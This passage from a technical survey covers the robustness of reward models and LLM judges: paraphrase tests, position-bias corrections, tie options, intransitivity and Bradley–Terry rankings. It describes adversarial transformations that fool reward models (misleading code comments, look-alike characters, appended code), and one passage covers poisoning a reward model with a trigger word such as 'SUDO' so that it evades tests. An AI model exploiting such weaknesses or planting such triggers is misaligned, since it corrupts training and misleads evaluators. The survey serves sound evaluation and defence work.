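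A reward model's preference between two candidates flips when paraphrasing them reduces the leader's margin by more than its original size. Suppose X scores 3.0 and Y scores 2.2, but their paraphrases score 2.4 and 2.7. X led by 0.8, but its paraphrase trails by 0.3. A tester can score several paraphrases of each candidate to see whether a lead is large compared with the variation due to wording.

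*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applies 28 transformations to pairs from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. Some follow fixed templates, such as putting ten quotation marks on each side of a text. Others imitate natural variation, including paraphrases and typing errors, and the rest target code, mathematics or safety. In one paraphrased pair, "Dolphin and shark" becomes "Shark and dolphin", and the longer answer it is compared with is also reworded.

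The researchers tested seven scalar models and three generative ones, which name the better of two candidates. The table shows the accuracy of three scalar models and, in the last column, a generative one, before and after each of six transformations. The first two rows use text, and the other four use Python programs.

| Transformation | Skywork-Reward-Llama-8B | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-27B | InternLM2-20B | Skywork-Critic-70B |
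|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 91% → 75% | 83% → 68% | 88% → 80% | 92% → 82% |
| Look-alike characters from other alphabets | 90% → 59% | 83% → 63% | 88% → 53% | 92% → 59% |
| Shortened variable names, spaces removed | 93% → 91% | 80% → 62% | 96% → 94% | 99% → 96% |
| "# bad" after every line of both programs | 93% → 93% | 80% → 60% | 96% → 94% | 99% → 99% |
| "# bad" in the right program, "# good" in the wrong one | 93% → 22% | 80% → 39% | 96% → 56% | 99% → 42% |
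| The other program's code added at the end | 93% → 15% | 80% → 49% | 96% → 39% | 99% → 49% |

Misleading comments barely affected Skywork-Reward-Llama-8B when both programs had the same ones. When the comments differed, the model preferred the wrong program 78% of the time, a large effect even for a hostile test.

The last row shows an order effect inside a single candidate. Every program in this test ends with a return statement, so Python never runs the code added after it, and the addition doesn't change whether the program works. Yet Skywork-Reward-Llama-8B preferred the wrong program followed by the right one in 85% of pairs. It may have treated the second version as a correction of the first.

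Here too, the change in accuracy can understate how many rankings changed. If accuracy falls from 91% to 75%, between 16% and 34% of the rankings must have changed. The accuracy of QRM-Llama-8B, another scalar model, rose from 70% to 91% when both programs had bad comments, so at least a fifth of its rankings changed. Testers should therefore report the share of pairs whose ranking stayed the same.

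Some of the changes may be reasonable. Llama-3-70B wrote the paraphrases, and the researchers checked only a small number by hand, so a rewrite may sometimes have made the better answer worse.

### Training on paraphrases

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues also trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. Their training data had a target score s for each response instead of a chosen and a rejected one. They paraphrased each response y as y′ and used the loss

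(r(y) − s)² + 10(r(y) − r(y′))²

The first term pulls the score towards its target, and the second penalises any difference between the scores of the original and the paraphrase. The table compares the resulting model with one trained without paraphrases, averaging over all applicable transformations.

| Part of RewardBench | Original pairs: standard | Original pairs: paraphrase-trained | Transformed pairs: standard | Transformed pairs: paraphrase-trained |
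|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Hard chat | 70.6% | 66.4% | 54.1% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 78.9% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| Code and mathematics | 86.6% | 84.9% | 65.9% | 69.1% |

The drop on chat shrank from 15.3 points to 7.9, and the improvement extended to transformations the model had not seen in training. Adding the paraphrases as ordinary training examples reduced the drop only to 12.2 points.

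Part of the gain comes from a lower starting point, since paraphrase training reduced accuracy on the original pairs in every row. On safety, it also reduced accuracy on the transformed pairs, so the smaller drop between the two was not an improvement. The researchers suggest that their training data contained too few safety examples. On code and mathematics, the model still lost 15.8 points.

The paraphrase-trained reward model was also more useful for choosing outputs. The researchers had each reward model pick the best of 64 responses, then used Llama-3-70B to compare the picks. In a second test, they trained a model on the picks. Across both tests, the paraphrase-trained reward model won up to 59% of the comparisons.

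### Scores without a scoring head

Any language model can provide a score without a linear head. An implicit reward model compares the probability that a trained model gives a response with the probability from the model it started as:

r(y) = β × ln(trained probability of y / starting probability of y)

The constant β only sets the scale. Because the formula scores one response at a time, order can't matter here either.

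In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained explicit reward models, which have a scoring head, and implicit ones on the same preferences, starting from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The explicit models did better when the test responses were paraphrases or translations. The implicit models did as well or better on mathematics and code, which differed in subject from the training data.

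Their explanation is that an explicit score depends on the hidden representation, which tends to be similar for texts with similar meanings, while an implicit score depends directly on the probabilities of particular tokens. Training can therefore raise the implicit score of one response without raising the score of a paraphrase, and may even lower the paraphrase's score.

They also tested a rival explanation, that implicit models do worse because they must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. The task was to recognise a route that visits every point in a network once and returns to the start. The implicit model picked the valid route in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model, even though the implicit model couldn't write a single valid route.

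### Paraphrase tests from 2026

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) searches for paraphrases that reverse a ranking. Its method finds the words that affect each score most, has GPT-4o replace them with equivalents, and repeats until the ranking flips. A successful search shows that such a paraphrase exists, but not how often an ordinary paraphrase would flip the ranking. The replacements also sometimes change the meaning slightly. In one example, a gentle reply to someone who drinks to feel better becomes one that begins "Wow, it seems like alcohol is your go-to", which a reader might reasonably like less.

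The same work considers a risk specific to downloaded models. Someone can poison the training data so that a particular word in the prompt, such as "SUDO", reverses the model's rankings. Ordinary paraphrases are unlikely to contain the word, so a poisoned model could pass both the swap test and a paraphrase test.

*RMGAP* (2026) rewords the prompt instead of the candidates. It uses three equivalent prompts for each of four response styles and tests whether reward models favour the requested style. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B averaged 70.0%, compared with 64.7% for the older Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B. These averages combine skill at matching styles with stability across wordings, so they don't isolate the effect of rewording.

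Paraphrasing doesn't always change reward models' preferences much. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) paraphrased every response in its collection and found that the preferences held. The responses in each pair differ in whether they meet a particular user's requirements, and a paraphrase should preserve that difference.

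## Reducing the effect of position

Position bias cannot affect a judge that scores candidates one at a time, but most judges compare two candidates in one prompt. The usual remedy is to run the judge on both orders and combine the verdicts, which takes two calls per pair.

### What to do with the flips

Suppose two chat models, X and Y, answer 100 questions. The judge picks X's answer in both orders on 40 questions, picks Y's in both orders on 20, and changes its pick when the order changes on the other 40, so its swap consistency is 60%.

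If the tester discards the flips, X wins 40 of the remaining 60 questions, or 67%. If each flip counts as a tie worth half a point, X scores 60%. Averaging the printed letters also gives 60%, because each flip gives both models one win.

Counting a win only when both orders agree is still common, as in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026). When the orders disagree, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends either declaring a tie or sending the pair to a human reviewer. With this judge, the reviewer would get 40 of every 100 pairs.

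Discarding the pairs on which a judge flips makes the test easier, because judges flip more often on close pairs. Brocai and Becker found that Gemma-3-12B was consistent on 57% of the closest pairs and 96% of those furthest apart. In a collection split evenly between the two, discarding flips at those rates would reduce the share of close pairs from 50% to 37%. Any accuracy figure for the remaining pairs should therefore come with the share of pairs kept. The remaining verdicts can also still be due to luck, since a judge that chose at random would pick the same answer in both orders for about half its pairs.

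Counting flips as ties keeps every pair but pulls the result towards 50%. If a judge is fully locked, always choosing the same letter, each model gets exactly half the points. This removes the bias but doesn't recover a preference, because the judge's choices never reflected one.

### Averaging probabilities or log-odds

The probabilities behind the letters may still contain a preference. The earlier judge gave the first slot 92% when it held X and 82% when it held Y. Averaging X's probabilities across the two orders gives 55%. Averaging the log-odds and converting back to a probability gives 62%, the figure expected if position had no effect.

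Both methods pick the same winner, so the choice between them matters only when the tester needs to know how strong the preference is. Averaging probabilities understates the preference, by more as the slot pull gets stronger. With a slot pull of 4 and a preference of 3, for example, the average probability of choosing X is 63%, but without the pull the judge would choose X 95% of the time.

Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, show that this distortion also causes problems when a tester combines judgments of many pairs. No single set of quality scores generally fits a biased judge's averaged probabilities, so the researchers estimate the effect of position separately and remove it.

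### Reading the probabilities in practice

Wang, Zhang and Choi measured how much accuracy a tester gains by combining the probabilities from the two orders before choosing a winner. This takes no extra calls but requires access to the probabilities. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench. In the first two columns, the judges wrote a short explanation and then named the better text. In the last column, they rated each text separately from 1 to 9 without an explanation, and the researchers averaged the possible ratings, weighting each by its probability.

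| Judge | Printed verdicts, both orders | Combined probabilities, both orders | Separate ratings, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.9% | 74.2% | 79.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 56.3% | 63.9% | 72.1% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 59.6% | 69.7% | 75.2% |
| GPT-4o | 88.4% | 88.6% | 88.0% |

The small judges gained 5 to 10 points when their probabilities from the two orders were combined, while GPT-4o gained almost nothing. Combining the probabilities changes the result only where the two printed verdicts conflict, so the gain shows that the small judges' probabilities still held a usable preference when their verdicts flipped. When Llama-3.1-8B could also declare a tie, its accuracy rose from 56.7% to 73.1%.

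Naming an outright winner on every conflicting pair makes the judge's results look more certain than they are. In the version with ties, Llama's predictions had a mean squared error of 0.265 when the researchers turned each combined result into a single verdict and 0.222 when they kept it as a weighted average. The average is therefore the better choice for a tester who uses the results for training.

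All three small judges did best when they rated texts separately. Rating eight candidates this way also takes only 8 calls, compared with 56 for judging all pairs in both orders. GPT-4o did best when judging pairs, reaching 90.5% with combined probabilities and no explanation.

Rating candidates separately removes the effect of their order, but *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that the order in which a rubric lists its scores can also bias the score a judge picks. It proposes running several balanced orderings of the rubric and combining the results, which offsets some of the computation that separate ratings save.

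### Correcting for the slot with one call per pair

A tester can also estimate the slot's pull without showing any pair twice. Let s be the judge's underlying score for a candidate and b the pull of the first slot. The tester shows X before Y, Y before Z, and Z before X. Added together, the three log-odds of choosing the first slot are

(s(X) − s(Y) + b) + (s(Y) − s(Z) + b) + (s(Z) − s(X) + b) = 3b

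The scores cancel when the three log-odds are added, leaving 3b. If the log-odds are 2.5, 2.2 and 1.3, they add up to 6, so the effect of position, b, is 2, and the judge's preference for X over Y is 2.5 − 2 = 0.5. This takes three calls instead of six.

Cai and colleagues apply the same idea to rankings of chat models. Each pair of models has answered many questions, and the correction needs only the judge's printed verdicts. They tested it on five order-sensitive judges, including Mistral-Small 3.2 and Qwen3-30B without reasoning. When only 5% of the comparisons appeared in the reverse order, a ranking that ignored order became much worse at predicting human choices, while the corrected ranking stayed stable.

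The method fails if the comparisons don't form a suitable loop. A leaderboard that always shows the new model first and the same baseline second has no loops, so a strong preference for the first position can't be distinguished from a weak baseline. The method also assumes that b is the same for every pair.

### A tie option with written reflections

Adding a tie option does not reliably reduce the effect of position by itself. When Zarei and colleagues added one to their question about overall quality, the share of changed verdicts, including changes to or from a tie, rose in six of the eight combinations of judge and prompt layout. DeepSeek-V3.1 hardly ever declared a tie, but its share of votes for the first slot rose from 76% to 85% when the prompt put the article first.

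They then tried a longer procedure. The judge first writes notes on each summary separately, covering factual consistency, informativeness, coherence and fluency. It then sees two summaries with their notes and names a winner or a tie on each criterion. The notes don't depend on the order, so the judge can reuse them in every comparison. Judging four summaries of one article takes 4 calls for notes and 12 for comparisons.

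The experiment tested the notes and the tie option separately and together. Using both cut changed verdicts by 44–65% in all eight settings, compared with criterion-by-criterion judging that used neither. The next table shows the results for the pairs when the article came last.

| Judge | Neither: same winner | Neither: flip | Both: same winner | Both: flip | Both: tie in one order | Both: tie in both orders |
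|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 65.9% | 34.1% | 23.6% | 2.5% | 9.5% | 64.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 62.5% | 37.5% | 29.2% | 2.2% | 10.8% | 57.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 50.1% | 49.9% | 13.2% | 7.8% | 19.9% | 59.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 17.8% | 82.2% | 8.9% | 9.3% | 27.1% | 54.7% |

Much of the gain came from judges declaring ties instead of choosing winners. GPT-OSS-120b's flips nearly disappeared, but the number of consistent winners it named also fell by almost two thirds. Across all eight settings, the judges declared a tie in both orders on 51–67% of the comparisons and named a consistent winner on 9–29%.

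Abstaining is still useful if the judge does it on pairs where it would otherwise have chosen by position. If judges declared ties at random, the flip rate among the remaining pairs would stay the same. With notes in both cases, adding the tie option lowered that rate from 39% to 10% for GPT-OSS-120b and from 31% to 7% for DeepSeek-V3.1, so these two open-weight judges mostly abstained on the pairs where position would have decided the winner. GPT-5-mini's rate rose slightly, from 35% to 37%. GPT-4o-mini's fell from 63% to 51%, which is about the rate that picking winners at random would produce.

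The frequency of ties also depended on the criterion. With the article last, GPT-OSS-120b rated the summaries as tied in both orders in 88% of fluency comparisons, which is plausible for summaries of similar length by capable models. For informativeness, it rated them as tied in both orders in only 7% of comparisons and chose the same winner in both orders in 65%.

The notes had an uneven effect. When DeepSeek-V3.1 judged informativeness and could declare a tie, adding notes reduced its flip rate from 53% to 7% if the article came last but raised it from 19% to 24% if the article came first. Adding notes changed the overall flip rate by more than the estimated noise in only 6 of 16 comparisons, while adding the tie option to criterion-by-criterion judging did so in all 16.

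The 44–65% figure also depends on what the procedure is compared with. Splitting the question into criteria had increased flips in seven of the eight forced-choice settings. Compared with a plain forced choice on overall quality, the full procedure reduced flips by 21–66% in seven settings but raised them from 28% to 36% for GPT-4o-mini with the article first. The experiment had no human labels, so it can't show whether the judges were right more often.

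### Rubrics, longer reasoning and panels

A judge may also change its verdict because it applies different standards in the two orders. In SAGE, a test suite that compares six answers to each question in pairs, with each pair shown in both orders, the judge can write one rubric per question and use it for every pair. This adds one call per question to the 30 that the comparisons need. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, which introduced SAGE, reports that such rubrics reduced changed verdicts by 16.1%. With that reduction, a judge that had changed 40% of its verdicts would still change about 34%.

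Raising GPT-OSS-120b's reasoning setting from low to high helped a little. This adds no calls, but each call produces more text. Removing the written explanation had a larger effect on some judges. Qwen3-30B became 52% less stable on answers of similar quality, while DeepSeek-V3 stayed steady or improved.

Explanations can also make the remaining conflicts more extreme. Wang, Zhang and Choi compared GPT-4o's preferences, on a scale from 0 to 1, across the two orders. The average gap was about 0.09 both with and without an explanation, but the average squared gap was 0.083 with one and 0.037 without. So an explanation led to fewer moderate disagreements and more near-total reversals. Averaging the two scores in a near-total reversal gives a result close to 0.5, which shows little preference for either answer.

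Panels gave small gains but needed three times as many calls. On answers of similar quality, a panel of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B changed 24.5% of its verdicts, compared with 25.0% for its best member. A weaker panel changed 40.0%, compared with 41.5% for its best member. When the answers differed more in quality, the relative gains were larger, at 7% and 13%. A panel can't cancel a bias that its members share, so a tester should look for judges that favour different positions on the same prompt.

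Debate looks like a poor use of model calls. When several copies of Qwen3-4B discussed each pair before voting, the share of verdicts that changed rose from 38.6% to 65.1%. With debate, Qwen3-30B's share fell from 64.9% to 51.8%, but this was still higher than the 41.3% it had in the main SAGE test without debate.

### What open weights allow

A team that has a judge model's weights can train it to ignore the order of the answers. Zhu, Wang and Wang did this in *JudgeLM* (2023) by swapping the two answers in training examples and changing the verdict to match. If the training set contains every pair in both orders, always choosing the first answer is right exactly half the time, so training no longer rewards the model for favoring one position.

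Training on swapped examples encourages consistency but does not guarantee it. A more direct approach would be to penalise position bias during training. If b is the judge's bias towards the first slot, in log-odds, then its log-odds of choosing that slot in the two orders add up to 2b. A penalty on the square of this sum pushes b towards zero without penalising the judge's preference between the two items. After training, one call per pair is sufficient if the judge's swap consistency on new pairs is high enough.

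SAGE compared six trained judges with the models they were trained from, using answers of similar quality. The judges' training differed in more than the use of swapped pairs, so the results show the effect of judge training as a whole.

| Starting model | Verdicts changed | Trained judge | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 68.7% | M-Prometheus-3B | 49.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 68.7% | JudgeLRM-3B | 75.7% |
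| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.5% | M-Prometheus-7B | 52.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.5% | JudgeLRM-7B | 64.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 76.5% | Prometheus-7B-v2.0 | 59.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.3% | Skywork-Critic-8B | 44.0% |

Five of the six became more stable, but even the best changed 44% of its verdicts, so a trained judge also needs a swap test. More recently, *FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) also trained the judge, while *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* (Yang, Bao and colleagues, 2025) left the judge unchanged and corrected its verdicts with a separate bias detector.

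Another approach changes how the judge reads the answers. PORTIA, a method from 2023, does this through the prompt, so it also works on closed models. It splits both answers into matching parts and shows the parts side by side, so neither answer comes entirely first. Programs are harder to split this way because a fragment may make no sense without the rest.

Open weights make it possible to change how a model's attention works. Normally the second candidate's tokens can attend to the first candidate's, but not the other way round. *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (2024) describes a method that lets each candidate attend to the other and assigns their positions by how much attention they receive, so their order in the prompt no longer affects the judgment. This improved accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning pairs by 8 to 10 percentage points in most cases. The method needs modified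 software and more computation per call, and the judge wasn't trained to process candidates this way.

### Choosing a remedy on a fixed budget

Suppose a team can make 2,000 calls and has an open-weight judge with a swap consistency of 60% under forced choice. It should first run 50 pairs in both orders, twice each, for 200 calls. If repeat agreement is also around 60%, most flips are noise, and the team needs a steadier judge or several runs per prompt. If it is around 95%, as assumed here, the order causes most of the flips.

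If the team wants to know which of two chat models wins more often, it could use the other 1,800 calls to judge 900 questions in both orders, or 1,800 questions in one order with each model first on half. If the verdicts split 40–20–40 as in the earlier example, the standard error of the win rate is about 1.25 percentage points with 900 questions and between 1.05 and 1.15 with 1,800. The single-order design is slightly more precise because a second call adds no information on pairs where the judge would repeat its choice. If the team has only 900 questions, or new answers are expensive, judging in both orders is the better choice.

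A team choosing the better of two programs for each of 600 problems needs a separate verdict on every pair. Judging each pair in both orders takes 1,200 calls and leaves about 240 pairs whose verdict changes with the order. Comparing programs usually requires reasoning before the verdict, so the probabilities of the answer letters would add little. The team should run the programs against any tests it has, then give the remaining inconsistent pairs to a judge from another model family, again in both orders.

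Even without any tests, that adds at most 480 calls and brings the total to 1,880. A panel of three judges on all 600 pairs would need 3,600 calls. If the second judge is consistent on half of the flips, a person would need to read the remaining 120 pairs.

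## From pairwise verdicts to a ranking, and whether the ranking is right

One settled verdict is enough to choose between two programs, but ranking ten means combining 45 verdicts. These can contradict each other even if none of them changes when the two programs in a pair are swapped.

### Cycles and ties

If a judge prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, its preferences aren't transitive. The three verdicts form a cycle, and no ranking can agree with all of them.

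A judge with reasonable standards can still produce a cycle. *TAME* (2026), which deals with systems that keep revising their own work, gives an example with three candidates scored in three categories:

| Category | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Second | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Third | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Suppose the judge prefers whichever candidate wins more categories. Then B beats A by two categories to one, C beats B, and A beats C, although all three have the same average. A system that replaced its current candidate whenever the judge preferred another could cycle through all three forever. Condorcet described the same paradox in 1785, with voters in place of categories.

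A judge that picks at random produces a cycle on 25% of triples, because two of the eight possible outcomes of three forced choices are cycles. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a collection of long answers to questions, reports violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for the open-weight Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. The paper leaves out some triples in which a cycle is impossible, so the rate for random picking rises to at least 33%.

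Ties allow a different contradiction, in which the judge rates X equal to Y and Y equal to Z but prefers X to Z. A judge whose underlying scores are transitive can still give these intransitive verdicts if it has a position bias. Suppose its scores, in log-odds, are 2 for X, 1 for Y and 0 for Z, and being shown first adds 1.5 to an item's score. That bonus is larger than the one-point gaps between X and Y and between Y and Z, so the judge picks whichever item comes first in those pairs, and the tester records two ties. The bonus is smaller than the two-point gap between X and Z, so X wins in both orders.

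This seems to be the most common case. Brocai and Becker found that Gemma-3-4B, whose flips all favoured the first slot, had tie contradictions of this kind on 27% of triples of school texts and 29% of triples of student essays. The much steadier Ministral-3-14B had them on about 4% of both. Across their judges, the rate of non-transitive triples correlated with the rate of flips at 0.93, so the transitivity test mostly measured position bias again.

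In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) recorded every flip as a tie and found contradictions in 15.2% of sets of answers when Llama-3.1-70B was the judge. Breaking ties with the judge's own probabilities reduced this to 4.4%. Brocai and Becker attribute 85–90% of the violations in that study to ties.

Published rates of non-transitivity are hard to compare because researchers count different things. Wang and colleagues counted a set of four or five answers as non-transitive if it contained any contradiction. A set of four contains four triples, so a rate of 15% could come from contradictions in only about 4% of triples.

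In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) report a much higher figure, 68%, for Qwen2.5-Max. They drew an arrow between each pair of answers, pointing both ways if the verdict flipped, and counted every answer on a loop as non-transitive. If A ties with B, B with C and C with D, all four count, even if the judge ranks every other pair in the expected order.

Testers should therefore report cycles separately from contradictions that involve ties. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) calculates the share of triples that form a cycle for each document and also reports how many documents have at least one cycle. That count shows whether the cycles are spread across many documents or come from a few difficult ones.

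### Cycles among verdicts that survive the swap

Discarding flips removes most of the ties. In their study of news summaries, Zarei and colleagues counted a triple only if the judge picked the same winner in both orders for all three pairs. Of 800 triples, between 117 and 365 qualified, depending on the judge and prompt layout. At most 1.7% of those were cycles, and four of the eight settings had none.

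DeepSeek-V3.1 has the smallest count with the article first, where its swap consistency of 47% was close to what coin tossing would give. A judge that tossed coins would keep its verdict on all three pairs in about 100 of the 800 triples, and about 25 of those would be cycles. DeepSeek-V3.1 had 117 such triples and no cycles. The verdicts that survived the swap therefore followed some stable ordering of the summaries, though not necessarily an ordering by quality.

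A result of zero from 117 triples is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.5%. The remaining triples are also the easier ones.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The usual way to turn verdicts into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each candidate a strength θ and assumes that

P(X beats Y) = σ(θ(X) − θ(Y))

Developers use the same formula to train scalar reward models, with scores in place of strengths. The software looks for the strengths that make the observed verdicts most likely. Only differences between strengths matter, so one candidate's strength can be set to 0.

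Suppose a judge compares three chat models on 90 questions per pair:

| Pair | Observed wins | Difference in strength | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| X over Y | 72 of 90 | 1.39 | 80% |
| Y over Z | 60 of 90 | 0.69 | 67% |
| X over Z | 80 of 90 | 2.08 | 89% |

With Z at 0, Y has a strength of 0.69 and X has 2.08. The model fits perfectly here because the third difference is the sum of the other two.

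If every pair has the same number of comparisons, ranking by strength gives the same order as counting wins. The model is more useful when some pairs are compared more often than others. Y wins 67% of its comparisons with Z but only 20% of those with X, so its raw win rate depends on which opponent it faced more often, while its strength takes the opponents into account.

A candidate that wins every comparison would have an infinite strength, so the software needs an extra assumption that keeps strengths within bounds.

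The model also produces strengths when no sensible ranking exists. If X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each on 60 of 90 questions, then each has 90 wins in 180 comparisons and all three get the same strength, as if they were tied. Testers can detect the problem only by comparing the model's predictions with the raw results, because the model predicts a 50% win rate for each pair and the observed rate is 67%. They should make this comparison before publishing a ranking, preferably on pairs they left out when fitting the strengths.

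### Rankings that depend on the baseline

Many leaderboards avoid most pairwise comparisons by comparing every model with one baseline. This is safe only if the judge's preferences are transitive. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, using AlpacaEval with 20 chat models and two closed judges, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo. They showed each pair in both orders and averaged the judge's probabilities.

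When GPT-4-Turbo judged three models of clearly different ability, its verdicts were non-transitive on 4.0% of questions, compared with 8.5% for three similar models. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was between 21% and 23% whichever models it compared, close to the 25% expected from coin tosses. The order of the answers affected at least one of its three verdicts on more than 96% of questions. But position bias wasn't the only cause, because GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were sometimes non-transitive even when swapping the answers changed none of them.

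These contradictions largely cancelled out over many questions. Xu and colleagues found no cycles among the models' overall win rates, but they did find smaller departures from the Bradley–Terry formula. GPT-4-Turbo won 50% of its comparisons with GPT-4o, which won 68% of its comparisons with Claude 3 Opus. The formula therefore predicts that GPT-4-Turbo would also win 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%.

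Even departures of this size can reorder models that are close together. The researchers made 20 rankings, each with a different model as the baseline. Only 20% of the models had the same rank in every ranking, and on average, two rankings put 61% of the models in the same position.

They then compared every model with every other (a round robin) and fitted Bradley–Terry strengths. The table shows how closely the rankings matched Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's votes. The last column uses one of the published correlations to calculate how many of the 190 model pairs were in the opposite order to the Arena's.

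| Method | Rank correlation | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| One baseline | 0.814 | 35 |
| Round robin | 0.854 | 30 |
| One baseline, corrected for length | 0.950 | 17 |
| Round robin, corrected for length | 0.964 | 13 |

The round robin fixed four or five pairs, while correcting for the judge's preference for long answers fixed 17 or 18. For this judge, length bias, which can't be detected by swapping the order of the answers, distorted the ranking far more than non-transitivity did.

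A round robin also requires many more comparisons, since adding a model to a leaderboard of 20 takes 20 sets instead of one. Xu and colleagues propose choosing each opponent based on the new model's results so far, much as a binary search narrows down a position. This takes about five sets and gave nearly the same rankings. They tested no open-weight judges, so the rates and the gains may not apply to them.

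### SAGE

SAGE, the December 2025 test suite from *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, needs no human labels. It has 650 questions, each with 15 pairs of answers. A judge evaluates each pair twice, giving 30 verdicts per question, and may declare ties.

The answers in the easy set come from six models of very different ability, from Llama-3.2-1B to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six answers in the hard set. This resembles training, where a judge has to compare several outputs from the same model.

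SAGE uses two measures. The first is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes when the two candidates are shown in the opposite order. The second is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that would have to change for them all to fit a single ranking, with ties allowed, so a judge whose verdicts already fit one scores 0.

The two measures overlap heavily. A flipped pair contains two verdicts that can't both be right, so it needs at least one change. Multiplying the share of flipped pairs by 15 therefore gives the number of changes that flips alone require. The last column of the table shows this number for the hard set.

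| Judge | Easy: pairs changed | Easy: changes needed | Hard: pairs changed | Hard: changes needed | Hard: required by flips alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (closed) | 7.2% | 1.1 | 25.0% | 4.1 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.8% | 1.5 | 33.1% | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.5% | 1.8 | 39.6% | 6.4 | 5.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6% | 1.9 | 38.8% | 6.1 | 5.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 16.0% | 2.5 | 46.0% | 7.8 | 6.9 |
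| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1% | 3.4 | 57.3% | 8.9 | 8.6 |
| People | 14.5% | 2.2 | 33.2% | 6.5 | 5.0 |

For most of the models, flips account for nearly all the changes needed. Verdicts that stayed the same after the swap rarely contradicted one another, as Zarei and colleagues also found for summaries. DeepSeek-V3.1 is a partial exception.

The human figures come from 20 graduate-level annotators and a sample of 50 questions. On the hard set, people seem about as inconsistent as Qwen3-235B, and the researchers conclude that human labels are an unreliable gold standard. But they gave the two orders of each pair to different annotators, so that no one could remember an earlier answer. The human figure therefore measures disagreement between people, while the model figures measure whether one judge agrees with itself. Disagreement between people may also explain why flips account for less of the human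 total, because verdicts from people with different standards can form cycles even if each person is consistent. A fairer comparison would give the two orders to two different models.

SAGE's second measure, the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to fit some order, also sets a minimum on a judge's errors. If the six answers have a true order, with or without ties, the judge must have gotten at least that many verdicts wrong. By this measure, Llama-3.1-8B was wrong on at least 8.9 of its 30 verdicts on average on the hard set, or 30%. The measure doesn't set a maximum, because a judge whose verdicts need no changes could still be wrong every time.

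Asking for ratings instead of comparisons can also produce a different ranking. Qwen3-235B's separate ratings agreed with its own pairwise verdicts on 70% of pairs in SAGE's easy set but only 33% in the hard set. In *TrustJudge*, Llama-3.1-70B's ratings conflicted with its verdicts on 23% of pairs. That study counts equal ratings as a conflict when the judge names a winner in the direct comparison, so a coarse rating scale causes some of these conflicts.

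### More than one ordering

The Bradley–Terry model assumes a single underlying order blurred by noise. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, September 2026) tested that assumption on seven open-weight models. In each of four tasks, the models compared pairs drawn from 50 items, choosing which city has more people, which isotope has the longer half-life, which joke is funnier, or which of two people a runaway car should hit. Each model saw every pair in both orders and under four wordings, several times each, with random labels for the items.

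If one order plus noise explains the choices, a model that picks X over Y 70% of the time and Y over Z 80% of the time should pick X over Z at least 80% of the time. A rate of 75% violates this without creating a cycle, because the model still usually prefers X to Z. The test can therefore find many violations in a judge that produces almost no cycles.

In nearly every combination of model and task, Chawla and colleagues found more violations than a single ranking with random noise could explain. The result held when they analyzed each wording and each presentation order separately. In one cycle, GPT-OSS-20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

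Their alternative is that a model has several orders and follows one of them on each run. Suppose it uses X > Y > Z, Y > Z > X and Z > X > Y equally often. X then beats Y in two of the three orders, Y beats Z in two, and Z beats X in two. This produces the 60-out-of-90 cycle from the earlier example, although each order is transitive.

The researchers fitted up to five orders to each model, giving each order its own Bradley–Terry strengths and share of random choices. The table shows the effective number of orders for five of the models. This number is close to 1 when one order has most of the weight and rises as the weight spreads over more orders.

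| Model | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 3.0* | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 1.0 | 3.5* | 4.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 4.1 | 1.6* | 3.0 |

(An asterisk marks a fit that did not converge well.)

The exact numbers are uncertain. The method allowed at most five orders, and in tests on artificial data it recovered up to four reliably but became less accurate with five. Values near 5 may mean only that the choices were too irregular for the method to describe.

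The stronger evidence comes from a prediction test. With the strengths fitted on four fifths of the pairs, several orders predicted the rest at least as well as one order in most cases. The gains were largest for moral dilemmas and half-lives.

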